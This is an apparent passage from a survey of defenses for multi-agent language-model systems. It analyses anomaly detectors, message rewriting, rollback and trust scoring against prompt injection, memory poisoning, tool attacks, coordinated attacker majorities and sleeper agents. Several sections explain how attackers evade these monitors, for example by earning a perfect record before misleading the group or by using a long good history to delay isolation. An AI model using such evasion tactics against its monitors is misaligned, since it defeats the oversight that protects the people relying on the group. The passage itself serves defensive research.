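The detectors above are trained in advance. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, instead train one while the agents talk. Their graph has a separate node for every agent in every round, with links from each round to the next. A graph neural network compresses each round, and a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines the rounds. Two further networks then try to reconstruct the latest messages and links from the compressed version. With $x_i$ as the embedding of agent $i$'s message and $\hat x_i$ as its reconstruction, training minimizes

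$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} = \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat x_i\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{links}}$$

together with a term that encourages compression. An agent that fits the general pattern is easy to reconstruct. GUARDIAN removes the agent with the largest error after each round, and the remaining agents continue without it.

In one example, four agents could not agree on a mathematics problem. GUARDIAN removed a malicious agent, then an honest one that had made a mistake, and the remaining two agreed on the correct answer.

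Most tests used four agents, one of them an attacker. On MMLU, the attacker lowered the accuracy of an ordinary debate among GPT-4o agents to 70.2 percent, while GUARDIAN reached 81.5 percent. But DyLAN, which selects useful agents and stops when they agree, reached 80.1 percent without an attack detector. A version of GUARDIAN that looked only at the current round reached 80.5 percent, so using earlier rounds added one point with GPT-4o. It also added one point with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.2 with GPT-3.5. With 100 questions and three repetitions, a difference of one point could easily be due to chance.

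Using history from earlier rounds sometimes lowered accuracy. In tests on difficult mathematics problems with no attacker, the full version was 56.2 percent accurate with four agents, compared with 49.3 percent for the current-round version. With seven agents, the full version was 45.5 percent accurate, compared with 53.2 percent for the current-round version.

In the same experiments, the Challenger and the Inspector, which had worked well for programming, lowered the accuracy of the attacked GPT-4o debate on MMLU from 70.2 percent to 45.2 and 38.6 percent, respectively. One possible reason is that the Challenger's instructions warned every agent of a "vicious agent" in the group, which may have made honest agents distrust each other.

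Zhou and colleagues also report that GUARDIAN correctly identified anomalous agents 67 to 95 percent of the time, counting early rounds more heavily. The rates were highest on FEVER, a test of whether evidence supports a claim. GPT-3.5 groups got only about a third of the FEVER questions right, so many agents were probably wrong, and removing one at random might often have counted as a correct identification.

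The GUARDIAN paper includes a theorem that the information flowing between agents stays within a bound. Its proof requires that a compressed message reveal at least as much about another agent's message as the original does. But the data-processing inequality, which the proof cites, shows that the compressed message reveals at most as much. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that errors will stop spreading, and the evidence for GUARDIAN comes from the experiments.

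### What the detectors respond to

In these quizzes, an attacker argues in a different style from the honest agents and supports a different answer, which is wrong. A detector can score well by recognizing the style or the disagreement. It cannot directly recognize the error, because embeddings record a text's topic and wording, and none of the four systems looks up facts.

G-Safeguard seems to rely heavily on the style of agents' messages. On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, Wang and colleagues told the attackers to treat a given answer as certainly right and to persuade the other agents of it. On GSM8K, they told the attackers to reject other agents' answers, even correct ones. Attackers with these instructions probably sound different from honest agents whatever the question is. Attackers with poisoned memories receive no such instructions, and G-Safeguard identified them only slightly better than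 chance after training on the persuasive attackers.

BlindGuard mainly detects agents that disagree with the group, and much of its accuracy comes from the embeddings it starts with. Miao and colleagues calculated the same anomaly score from SentenceBERT embeddings without any training. For memory attacks on CommonsenseQA, this untrained version had an AUC of 71 to 75 percent, compared with 73 to 76 percent for the full method. For injected prompts, training raised the AUC by 7 to 20 points in three layouts but lowered it slightly in random graphs.

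XG-Guard is trained on honest replies by comparing each one with the theme of its own conversation and with the theme of a different one. This should make it good at detecting replies that stray from the subject, and the results fit that explanation. Its AUC was around 99 percent for tool attacks, where a request for someone's personal details stands out, and 87 to 91 percent on CommonsenseQA, where the wrong answer concerns the same subject as the right one.

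Miao and colleagues examined a case that illustrates the weakness, in which agents had to estimate how likely it was that a pupil would have to hand in his homework. Most agents multiplied the given probabilities. BlindGuard flagged honest agents that added an assumption or set out the calculation in an unusual format. It missed malicious agents that stayed on the subject and raised plausible doubts, for example by saying that substitute teachers often collect homework too.

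Other detectors use different evidence. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes one that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing its text. Customers of commercial services usually can't access these. *SentinelAgent* (2025) uses a language model to check individual agents, links and whole paths for violations of a security policy. This could reveal a series of steps that look harmless individually but have a harmful result, but the monitoring model would also be a target.

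### Honest minorities and hostile majorities

Detectors that measure distance from the group assume that most members are honest and similar. Pan and colleagues state this assumption openly. A small calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose eight agents form two camps, with a similarity of 1 within each camp and 0.2 between them. Ignoring BlindGuard's learned compression, a member of a camp of $m$ agents has an average similarity to the group of

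$$\frac{m + 0.2\,(8-m)}{8}$$

With five honest agents and three attackers, this value is 0.70 for the honest agents and 0.50 for the attackers, so the detector correctly flags the three attackers. With five attackers and three honest agents, the values are reversed and the detector isolates every honest agent, leaving only attackers in the group. This is worse than having no defense.

This happens only if the attackers agree. If five attackers all gave different answers, each with a similarity of 0.2 to everyone else, each attacker's average similarity would be 0.30 and each of the three honest agents' would be 0.50. Honest agents are protected when they form the largest group giving similar answers. Unsupervised detection is therefore better suited to scattered faults than to coordinated attackers. Yang and colleagues similarly note that agreement between compromised agents is not independent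 evidence for what they say.

Honest agents can also become a minority during a run. In undefended star-shaped networks of DeepSeek-V3 agents on CommonsenseQA, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 25 percent to 48 percent after one round and 66 percent after two. If a detector misses the attackers at first, the agents that still hold the right answer may later be the outliers. The detector therefore has to act early, when there is little conversation to analyze.

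Cutting off the wrong agents does measurable harm. Pan and colleagues also tested DOMINANT, an older anomaly detector not designed for groups of language-model agents. For memory attacks in a star network, its AUC was 27 percent, which implies that more than nine in ten of its flags were on honest agents. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 49 percent, compared with 26 percent without a defense.

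The published tests of these systems mostly leave out the difficult cases. BlindGuard and XG-Guard were tested with three attackers per group, and GUARDIAN usually with one among four agents. A supervised detector might still recognize attackers by their style when they form a majority, but the published results do not show whether it can. The share of bad members can also change while a group works. Yang and colleagues note that where agents can join freely or start new agents, the share depends on who counts as a member.

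An agent may behave unusually because of its role, not because it is compromised. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) independently tests two defenses, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, on a recommender system in which some agents represent users and others represent items. G-Safeguard, retrained on labelled data, reduced the contamination of user agents in every case. BlindGuard reduced it only moderately, and not in every setting. The paper suggests this may be because item agents vary widely in how many contacts they have, which makes normal behavior hard to define. Normal behavior could also be hard to define in groups with a planner, a programmer and a critic, since a critic is supposed to disagree.

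An honest dissenter is most valuable when the rest of the group is wrong, as in the cube problem, where only one of three agents began with the right answer. In such a group, a detector based on similarity could flag the agent that is right. A developer could reduce this risk by checking a flagged agent's claim against a source or a calculation, and cutting the agent's links only if the claim fails.

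## Blocking, rewriting and undoing harmful messages

Isolating a compromised agent deprives the group of that agent's skills, and agents it has already persuaded keep repeating its claim. These persuaded agents seldom recover by themselves. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that had received false information and started with a wrong answer ended with the right one only 10 to 36 percent of the time, depending on the model and the make-up of the group. Several newer defenses therefore try to repair the group as well as cut links between agents.

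*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared cutting links between agents with repairing their messages, using the same system for both. The system normally corrects the messages through which an attack entered and has the agents redo what followed. When it cut links instead, the share of tasks on which most agents resisted the attack fell from 83.3 to 76.7 percent for injected prompts, by 8 points for memory attacks and by 10 points for tool attacks. The agents in these tests all worked on the same question, so the loss would probably be larger in a group where only one agent can, for example, query a database.

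### Treating attackers and infected agents differently

INFA-Guard, by Zhou and colleagues, distinguishes attackers from the agents they have infected. Like G-Safeguard, it uses a graph neural network trained on labelled attacks. For each agent, the network receives an embedding of the latest message, the change since the previous round and the average of all messages so far. The change helps identify infected agents, which start out like their honest neighbors and then move toward the attacker's answer. The network gives each agent $i$ two probabilities, $P_i^{\text{atk}}$ for being an attacker and $P_i^{\text{inf}}$ for being infected.

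Since an infection has to arrive through a neighbor, training adds a penalty for marking an agent as infected when none of its neighbors looks suspicious:

$$P_i^{\text{inf}}\,\big(1-\max_j P_j^{\text{atk}}\big)^2\,\big(1-\max_j P_j^{\text{inf}}\big)^2$$

where $j$ runs over the agent's neighbors. Suppose an agent's infection probability is 0.8. If no neighbor scores above 0.1 on either count, the penalty is 0.52. If one neighbor has an attack probability of 0.9, the penalty drops below 0.01.

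INFA-Guard applies the same reasoning during a run. When it marks an agent as infected but finds no suspicious neighbor, it clears the agent only if the agent is more than two links from any known attacker and its infection probability is not clearly rising. Otherwise it relabels the most suspicious neighbor as an attacker or as infected. It could therefore mislabel an innocent agent, because an honest agent can switch to a wrong answer and look infected even when no attacker is present.

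INFA-Guard then replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent that seems least likely to be an attacker. The copy has the same model, role, memory and tools as the original. Infected agents stay in the group, but GPT-4o rewrites their latest replies. Replacing an attacker with a copy keeps messages flowing along the attacker's links, but the group loses any skill that only the replaced agent had. If a copy of the writer replaces the database agent, the group has two writers and no access to the database. In a vote, the copied agent's mistakes would also count twice.

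In random graphs of GPT-4o-mini agents, the attack success rate after three rounds, averaged over five kinds of attack, was 44.8 percent without a defense, 17.4 percent with G-Safeguard and 10.6 percent with INFA-Guard. For tool attacks on Qwen3-235B agents, AgentSafe, which restricts the data that agents can pass on, had a rate of 0.3 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for INFA-Guard. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless write that INFA-Guard had the lowest rate in every scenario.

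When rewriting messages, INFA-Guard instructs GPT-4o to remove misleading content and "give the correct answer". GPT-4o is a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, so some of the improvement may come from a better model answering the questions. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because the Inspector agent also ran on GPT-4o in these tests and left a higher ASR than INFA-Guard for all five attacks on GPT-4o-mini groups. The Inspector agent also read more than twice as much text as the group's agents, while INFA-Guard's rewriting added only 7 percent to the text read and 9 percent to the text written.

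### Tracing a claim back to its source

PropGuard acts later than INFA-Guard, after three full rounds in most tests. It records these rounds in a graph like GUARDIAN's, with one node per agent per round, so eight agents and three rounds give 24 nodes. It then follows five steps.

1. A graph neural network reads only the agents' responses and picks the three most suspicious nodes.
2. Starting from each of these, an inspector explores the record. The inspector is a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, that can read the messages, memories and tool outputs of nearby nodes. It adds one node at a time to a list of suspects until it decides to stop.
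3. GPT-4o-mini judges whether each suspect is harmful and whether the problem came from a message, a tool output, a memory or the agent itself.
4. Harmful nodes with no harmful node before them count as sources. PropGuard deletes the poisoned memory or tool output and writes a new response for each source.
5. Every agent whose later messages depended on a source answers again, in the original order.

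Yan and colleagues trained the inspector by reinforcement learning on simulated attacks, where they knew which nodes the attack had contaminated. The reward for a list of suspects $H$ is

$$R(H)=\lambda_1 F_1(H,Z)+\lambda_2\sum_{v\in H}\big(p(v)-\gamma\big)$$

where $Z$ is the set of contaminated nodes and $F_1$ measures how well the two sets match, with 1 for a perfect match. The second term adds each node's suspicion score $p(v)$ from step 1 and subtracts a fixed charge $\gamma$, which discourages the inspector from listing everything. The training made a difference. On CommonsenseQA, the ASR was 18.3 percent with the trained inspector and 27.3 percent with a simple rule that always added the most suspicious neighboring node.

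One of the paper's examples shows why the first step is not enough. Eight agents discussed whether light fixtures are a fixed asset, which they are. Three agents had poisoned memories, and after three rounds the group voted five to three for the wrong answer. The graph neural network gave its highest scores to three honest agents, two of which had answered correctly throughout. A defense that isolated these three would have removed two of the three remaining correct votes. Instead, the inspector started from them and followed the links back to all three attackers. PropGuard also wrongly blamed one honest agent, but the only effect was an unnecessary rewrite of that agent's first answer. After the replay, all eight agents gave the right answer.

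The next table gives the ASR after three rounds in random graphs of GPT-4o-mini agents. INFA-Guard appears twice because Yan and colleagues tested it again under a similar protocol.

| Source of the results | Defense | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFA-Guard paper | None | 59.3 | 41.0 | 67.5 | 38.3 |
| INFA-Guard paper | G-Safeguard | 31.7 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 18.0 |
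| INFA-Guard paper | INFA-Guard | 23.3 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| PropGuard paper | None | 44.7 | 44.3 | 48.3 | 45.7 |
| PropGuard paper | G-Safeguard | 27.3 | 18.7 | 25.3 | 18.3 |
| PropGuard paper | INFA-Guard | 28.7 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| PropGuard paper | PropGuard | 18.3 | 12.3 | 7.3 | 7.7 |

In the second set of tests, INFA-Guard did slightly worse than G-Safeguard on CommonsenseQA, and its ASR for tool attacks was eight times as high as in its own paper. Its advantage over simple isolation therefore seems less certain than that paper suggests. PropGuard's figures come only from its developers, so tests by others may also show weaker results.

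PropGuard may have to replay many nodes even when it repairs only a few. In another example, it corrected only 3 of the 24 nodes, but the agents were so densely linked that all eight had to repeat both later rounds. A replay takes less computation when the agents are sparsely linked or the defense detects the attack early.

A defense can also try to identify the attacker by working backward from the group's answer and estimating how much each agent contributed to it. *Monitoring LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assigns blame this way. But the agent that contributed most to a wrong answer may not have originated it. In a star network, an attacker at the edge can mislead the hub, which then misleads everyone else. The hub contributes most to the error even though it is only infected. Zhou and colleagues similarly object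 that methods that give each agent a single score often confuse infected agents with attackers. Isolating the hub would stop the false claim from spreading, but it would also cut the honest agents off from each other.

### Correcting false sentences

Some defenses leave the agents in place and correct their messages. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) describes ARGUS, a system that puts a corrective agent on a limited number of links. In the first round, ARGUS chooses links that lie on many shortest paths. The corrective agent reads each message on these links sentence by sentence, checks the claims against its own model's knowledge, and rewrites false ones with an explanation. It also guesses what the attacker wants the group to believe. In later rounds, ARGUS moves the corrective agent to links whose messages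 resemble that goal, and also considers each link's position and traffic.

The corrective agent relies only on its model's knowledge, so ARGUS can correct a false statement about chemistry, but probably not one about this morning's stock level. Li and colleagues acknowledge that information that changes over time would need other safeguards.

The researchers tested ARGUS on 108 realistic tasks with four models. Under attack, groups completed an average of 70.8 percent of the tasks without a defense and 78.0 percent with ARGUS. Without an attack they completed 87.5 percent, so the corrections made up for roughly half of the damage. The researchers also scored how much misinformation reached the final output, on a scale from 0 to 10. For injected prompts, giving the corrective agent the true facts lowered the score only from 3.50 to 3.32. The score rose to 4.55 when the agent could not move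 to other links, and to 4.63 without repeated correction. Where and how often the agent intervened seems to have mattered more than whether it had the true facts.

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, check every agent's response instead of selected links. After each round, a language model labels each sentence as true or false, states its confidence and writes a correction for each false one. An agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidences for its false sentences:

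$$\Omega_i=\sum_{m:\ \text{sentence } m \text{ is false}}\rho_{i,m}$$

If the score exceeds a threshold, the system, called STAR, sends the corrected response to the other agents and excludes the original agent from the final vote. Because the score is a sum over sentences, a long honest message with several small mistakes can score higher than a short lie. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker wrote two true sentences and a false conclusion, and the checking model's confidence that the conclusion was false was only 0.4. An honest message with two sentences rated 0.4 would score 0.8.

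Luo and colleagues tested STAR on groups of five agents, two of them malicious. They also separately tested its two parts, correcting suspects' messages and excluding suspects from the vote. Averaged over three sets of questions, three models and two kinds of attack, the groups answered 33.0 percent of questions correctly without a defense. Excluding suspects from the vote, which helps little once they have persuaded the other voters, raised this to 45.0 percent. Correcting their messages raised it to 63.8 percent, and doing both raised it to 69.8 percent.

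STAR works best when the attacker's errors are factual. It did better than G-Safeguard in all 12 comparisons on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, but in only three of six on LogiQA, a test of logical inference. An argument can reach a false conclusion from sentences that are each true, and a model that checks one sentence at a time may accept them all. STAR identified more than 70 percent of the malicious agents in every setting, but this figure does not measure how often STAR wrongly accused honest agents.

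Checking every sentence also uses many extra tokens. STAR doubled the number of tokens the group used per question. In the same comparison, ARGUS multiplied it by 7.7, while the Challenger and Inspector together multiplied it by 1.4.

### Stopping a message before delivery

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) decides whether to deliver a message by estimating what it would do to the group, whereas ARGUS and STAR judge whether the message is true. Acting before delivery matters because the harm can be hard to undo. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), one wrong message led agents to abandon up to 32 percent of their correct answers, even though they had enough evidence to keep them, and removing the wrong messages recovered only part of the loss. If a message leads an agent to send private data to an outsider, no later repair can retrieve the data.

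SAIGuard represents each agent's role, memory, tools and history as a list of numbers and adds an embedding of the new message to the recipient's list. A graph neural network then spreads the message's effect along the links between agents, with one layer for each simulated round, and predicts a state for each agent and one for the whole group. A second network, trained only on harmless conversations, tries to reconstruct these states. SAIGuard treats a large reconstruction error as a warning, as GUARDIAN does.

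SAIGuard sets the alarm threshold from the errors it makes on harmless conversations:

$$\tau = m + 3 \times 1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}$$

where $m$ is the median error and MAD is the median distance of the errors from $m$. If $m$ is 0.10 and MAD is 0.02, the threshold is 0.19. There is one threshold for individual agents and another for the group, and exceeding either raises an alarm.

SAIGuard's response to a harmful message depends on where the message came from. It blocks messages from outside. If someone has altered a message between two agents, it discards the message and asks the sender to write it again. Asking for a rewrite works only if the sender has not been compromised, because a compromised sender would presumably repeat the falsehood.

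The simulation is much simpler than the conversation it represents. It did not predict what any agent would say, and in the experiments it had two layers, so it covered effects up to two links away. On a set of memory attacks, removing the simulation lowered the full system's F1 score for detecting harmful messages only from 98.7 percent to 96.0 percent.

Shi and colleagues motivate the simulation with a tool attack on six agents that changed no agent's state by more than 3 percent but changed the group's state by 52 percent. If the group's state is a sum or an average of the agents' states, a gap this large requires those states to nearly cancel out. The 52 percent change may therefore be due more to how the group's state is measured than to how attacks spread.

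Averaged over four kinds of attack and four layouts, the attack success rate (ASR) was 5.4 percent with SAIGuard, 16.5 percent with XG-Guard, 17.4 percent with G-Safeguard and 34.6 percent without a defense. Group accuracy was 89.8 percent with SAIGuard and 80.1 percent with XG-Guard. Most of SAIGuard's advantage over XG-Guard came from memory attacks, where the ASR was 3.4 percent with SAIGuard and 39.0 percent with XG-Guard. For injected prompts, the two had almost the same ASR.

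The comparison favors SAIGuard because the researchers replaced each malicious prompt it detected with a harmless one, which turned the attacker back into an honest agent. The other defenses could only isolate the attacker. A group of eight agents counted as correct if at least four of them were. If isolated attackers still counted among the eight, the other defenses needed four of the five honest agents to be right, while SAIGuard needed any four of the eight. An operator who can intercept a malicious prompt would have the same advantage, but an operator whose supplier delivers a compromised agent would not.

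SAIGuard made few errors in tests on memory attacks, but most of its alarms could be false where harmful messages are rare. In those tests, 98.4 percent of the messages it flagged were harmful, and it caught 99.0 percent of the harmful ones. XG-Guard and G-Safeguard, which act afterwards, missed a somewhat larger share of attackers in tests by Pan and colleagues, although they classified agents rather than messages and always flagged as many agents as there were attackers. Three of every eight agents in SAIGuard's tests were under attack. If the same share of messages was harmful, SAIGuard wrongly flagged about 1 percent of harmless messages. At that rate, about nine out of ten alarms would be false in a group where one message in a thousand is harmful.

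The paper does not report the overhead of running the defense. The networks that check each message are small, so a check probably takes much less compute than generating an agent's reply. However, every message has to wait for the check, and every false alarm either blocks useful information or requires another reply. A defense that acts after the round, such as INFA-Guard, does not delay messages within the round but allows some harm before it responds.

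### What each response needs and what it leaves behind

Besides stopping a message before anyone reads it, a defender can isolate an agent, replace it, rewrite its messages or roll the group back to an earlier state.

| Response | What the defender must observe | What the defender must trust | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Enough messages to identify the agent | The detector | The lost skill, infected agents and anything they have written |
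| Replace | The same, and which agent is safe to copy | The detector and the copied agent | The lost role, infected agents and anything they have written |
| Rewrite | The content of each message, and evidence about its claims | The rewriting model | Beliefs from earlier messages, and the compromised agent's use of its tools |
| Roll back | A record of what each agent read and wrote | The record, the diagnosis and the new responses | Actions outside the conversation, such as payments and emails |

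Isolating an agent requires the least information, so it is a sensible first step when the agent can do immediate damage. Rewriting messages preserves more of the group's work but gives the model that rewrites them great influence, because its corrections reach many agents and look authoritative. If that model is wrong about a fact, it will replace an honest agent's correct statement with a false one. Rewriting an agent's messages also doesn't stop it from deleting files or sending money, so the defender has to withdraw those permissions separately.

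### Why containment is not recovery

Containment means stopping the false claim from spreading. Recovery means restoring the group's work to what it would have been without the claim, or as close to that as possible. The difference matters most when agents write plans and files, or act on them.

Suppose a group of agents is buying parts for €100,000 and has a budget of €110,000. The import duty is 10 percent, but a compromised research agent reports that there is none. The planning agent enters a total cost of €100,000 in a shared plan. The budget agent sees €10,000 left over and assigns it to advertising. The purchasing agent orders the parts, and another agent books the advertisements. A defense then identifies and isolates the research agent.

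The plan is still €10,000 short, even though the attack is now contained. No agent repeats the claim about the duty, so an ASR calculated from the agents' later messages could be zero. Searching the files for the false claim would not find the problem, because the plan contains only a total and the budget only an amount for advertising.

Replaying the conversation would not be enough either. Yan and colleagues tested PropGuard on questions, where correcting the agents' responses also corrects the result. But here the budget agent would open the plan during the replay and read the wrong total again. The defender would first have to restore the plan as it was before the false report, then have the planning agent and the budget agent redo their work, in that order. The purchasing agent should not simply repeat its step, because it might order the parts twice. Someone would still have to find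 the money for the duty or cancel the advertisements, and cancelling may incur a fee.

A defender can contain an attack with only the current messages and the power to block them. Recovery requires records that the group started keeping before the attack: earlier versions of its files, a list of what each agent read before it wrote, and a log of actions that affected the outside world. The defender also needs to check independently that the repair worked, in this case by recalculating the cost from the official duty rate. Asking the agents whether the plan now looks right would be a poor substitute, because some may still believe that there is no duty.

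## Weighting agents by their track record

Blocking a message or isolating an agent requires a firm judgment that it is bad. A softer defense gives each agent a credibility weight, which sets how much its messages count, and lowers the weight as the agent's record gets worse. Misjudging an honest agent then does less harm, because the agent still contributes and can regain its weight. But a compromised agent also keeps some influence. The defense needs evidence of who was right, which can come from a judge, from test questions or from the messages themselves.

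### Credibility scoring step by step

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) describes a group that answers a series of questions and carries each agent's score from one question to the next. Scores run from 0 to 1, and every agent starts at 0.5. After each question, the group receives a reward $r$ between −1 for a misleading answer and 1 for a good one. The reward comes from a reference answer or a judge, usually another language model. The system then estimates how much each agent contributed to the answer.

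If the agents don't communicate, the system can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a reward fairly. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the reward when its answer joins the pool, taken over every possible order of adding the answers one at a time. For five agents, this requires the reward for up to 32 combinations of answers. If the agents do communicate, each combination would need a new conversation, because leaving out one agent changes what the others write. In that case, the system gives the conversation to a judge model and asks it to divide the credit.

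The score $c_i$ of agent $i$ then changes in proportion to its contribution $k_i$:

$$c_i(t) = c_i(t-1)\,\big(1+\eta\,k_i\,r(t)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. An agent that contributed a lot to a wrong answer loses the most. The rule only works if $k_i$ measures the size of an agent's influence. An attacker that lowers the reward can have a negative Shapley value, and multiplying this by a negative reward would raise its score. A developer who uses Shapley values could avoid this by leaving $r$ out of the formula, since the Shapley value already reflects whether the agent helped or harmed.

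The scores enter the next answer in one of two ways. A coordinator model can read all the agents' answers together with their scores and write the final answer. Alternatively, the system converts each answer $o_i$ into an embedding $v(o_i)$, calculates the weighted average

$$x = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} c_i\,v(o_i)$$

and picks the answer whose embedding is closest to it.

Suppose a group has one honest agent, which is always right, and two compromised agents that agree on a false answer every time. For simplicity, assume that the answer with the highest total score wins, the learning rate is 0.5, and the judge correctly splits the blame for each wrong answer equally between the two compromised agents.

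| Question | Honest agent's score | Combined score of the compromised agents | Group's answer | New score of each compromised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Wrong | 0.50 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Wrong | 0.375 × 0.75 = 0.281 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.56 | Wrong | 0.281 × 0.75 = 0.211 |

On the fourth question, the compromised agents have a combined score of 0.42 and the honest agent wins. An ordinary majority vote would keep giving wrong answers. But the group gives three wrong answers first, and with a learning rate of 0.1 it would give 14. The two score updates that Ebrahimi and colleagues report fit a rate of about 0.1, if the system also rescales the scores after each question so that their squares add up to one. Rescaling does not change the ratios between scores, so it would not reduce the number of wrong answers.

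### How much the scores helped

In the main experiments, three of five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. The agents ran on small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, with the stronger GPT-4o mini as judge. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that credibility scores raised accuracy by 6 to 30 percentage points over the same coordinator without scores. Individual results vary more, from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 51, both on open-ended research questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, LLaMA 3.2 agents in a chain ordered by credibility improved from 23 to 42 percent accuracy, though the results table gives 43 percent and a gain of 20 points.

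Majority voting did better than credibility scoring on GSM8K, even though most of the agents were hostile. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to errors in judging what each agent contributed to a chain of mathematical reasoning. Attackers also sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, which helped majority voting.

For the LLaMA agents on GSM8K, stopping the agents from communicating helped more than the credibility scores did. Agents that answered without communicating reached 57.6 percent with the scores and 54.0 percent without them, both well above the scored chain's result.

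On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, accuracy stayed close to 31 percent whether the group contained one attacker or four, while simpler methods never exceeded 24 percent. Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so this accuracy was only about 6 percentage points above chance.

### Test questions with known answers

The trust-adaptive defense by Abedini and colleagues weights agents without a judge. The group's owner occasionally asks questions whose answers the owner already knows, and records each agent's answer before that agent hears from the others. In one version, the agents answer ten such questions in advance, and each agent's weight is fixed at the square of its accuracy, so an agent with 80 percent accuracy gets a weight of 0.64. In another, every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner updates the weights on a random fifth of the questions during the work.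 A third version combines the two.

The agents receive these weights as text rather than applying them numerically. The system writes each sender's weight next to its message and tells the recipients to add up the weights behind each option and choose the option with the highest total. Agents can't see their own weight or change anyone's.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model described earlier predicts how much such weights should help. In the group of six with a susceptibility of 0.5, lowering the trust weight on the attacker from 0.2 to 0.05 in a complete graph reduces the attacker's share of the group's average opinion from 0.31 to 0.21. One sixth of that average is the attacker's own opinion, which the defense can't change. The weight of the attacker's answer in the honest agents' opinions falls more sharply, from 0.17 to 0.05.

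If the attacker is the hub of a star, its share stays at 0.58 because the leaves receive messages from no other agent. A designer could instead let agents move the withdrawn trust back to their own first answer, which would have the same effect as making them more stubborn.

The table gives the attack success rates in percent, averaged over both sets of questions and all three attacker positions. In the last two columns, the attacker answered the ten advance questions correctly and then began to mislead the group.

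| Model | No defense | Ten advance questions | Random updates | Ten advance questions, patient attacker | Advance questions and random updates, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49 | 21 | 35 | 78 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 3 | 5 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 2 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 46 | 17 |
| Average | 22 | 7 | 12 | 73 | 22 |

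Against an attacker that was wrong from the start, the ten advance questions cut the average rate by more than two thirds. Random updates also helped four of the five models but made MiniMax-M2.5 more vulnerable. The averages combine results across the attacker's positions, so they don't show whether the defense had any effect against an attacker at the hub.

Against a patient attacker, fixed weights were much worse than no defense. The attacker had earned a perfect record, honest agents had made ordinary mistakes, and every agent had instructions to follow the agents with the best records. On average, random updates only brought the rate back to where it was without any defense. With these updates, Ministral and Qwen3 were better protected than without trust weights, while the other three models were worse protected.

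### Agents that turn bad late

Security researchers call an agent that behaves well until some trigger activates it a sleeper agent. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, address this threat with a trust score that is meant to fall quickly and recover slowly. In simplified form, the score is

$$T = \frac{S}{S+U}$$

where $S$ grows by one for each message judged safe and $U$ grows by a large penalty for each message judged unsafe. For more critical tasks, the system multiplies both steps by a larger factor. When $T$ falls below 0.3, it isolates the agent and puts a fresh copy with an empty memory in its place.

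Li and colleagues write that one malicious action can make trust collapse, but whether it does depends on how long the agent has behaved well. With a penalty of 10, two unsafe messages after six safe ones bring the score down to 0.23, and the system isolates the agent. After 60 safe messages, the first unsafe one lowers the score only to 0.86, and isolation takes 15 of them. A long good record protects the kind of agent that the defense is meant to catch, because the formula counts old messages as much as new ones. Giving older messages less weight would reduce the problem.

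The paper's case study shows a similar delay. A programming agent mixed attacks with normal work. Its score dropped after attacks at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered each time, and the system did not isolate the agent until turn 69.

DynaTrust limits the harm from this delay by also checking instructions before any agent carries them out. A small model screens each instruction and passes doubtful cases to a jury of other agents whose roles fit the subject. Each juror's vote counts in proportion to its trust score and stated confidence. On a mix of programming tasks and harmful requests, with four existing agent systems and five language models, DynaTrust blocked 92.4 percent of attacks on average, compared with 48.7 percent for AgentShield, an earlier defense that audits interactions without a memory of past behavior. DynaTrust without its trust record still blocked about 80 percent, so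 the checks account for most of the blocking. The record mainly helped by reducing the share of harmless tasks wrongly flagged from about 6.6 to 2.2 percent.

Li and colleagues also tested a stricter policy that isolated agents after a single failed check. It blocked slightly more attacks than DynaTrust, 94.8 percent, but the group completed only 66.5 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 84.9 percent under DynaTrust and 85.4 percent without a defense. This is good evidence for tolerating occasional failures, at least when a separate check catches individual attacks. But the attacks came from a collection of openly harmful requests, and a jury would probably find a subtle programming error much harder to recognize.

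The jury also has to be honest. Li and colleagues acknowledge that compromised agents that dominate one subject could vouch for each other.

### Scoring the message instead of the sender

A defense can also judge each message on its own, regardless of how the sender behaved before. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) does this using a language model's attention, the weights with which the model combines earlier pieces of text when it computes the next one. The study collected more than 20,000 messages, most of which had exactly one flaw: they were false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. Flawed messages drew more attention than sound ones, and different flaws affected different attention heads, the parallel units that compute these weights.

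The A-Trust method calculates the average attention that each of the 32 heads in Llama 3.1 8B gives to a message. Six simple classifiers turn these 32 numbers into a probability for each flaw, and the system blocks the message if any probability exceeds its threshold. The agents can run on another model, even a commercial one, because Llama only has to read their messages. A-Trust worked about as well when the agents ran on GPT-4o.

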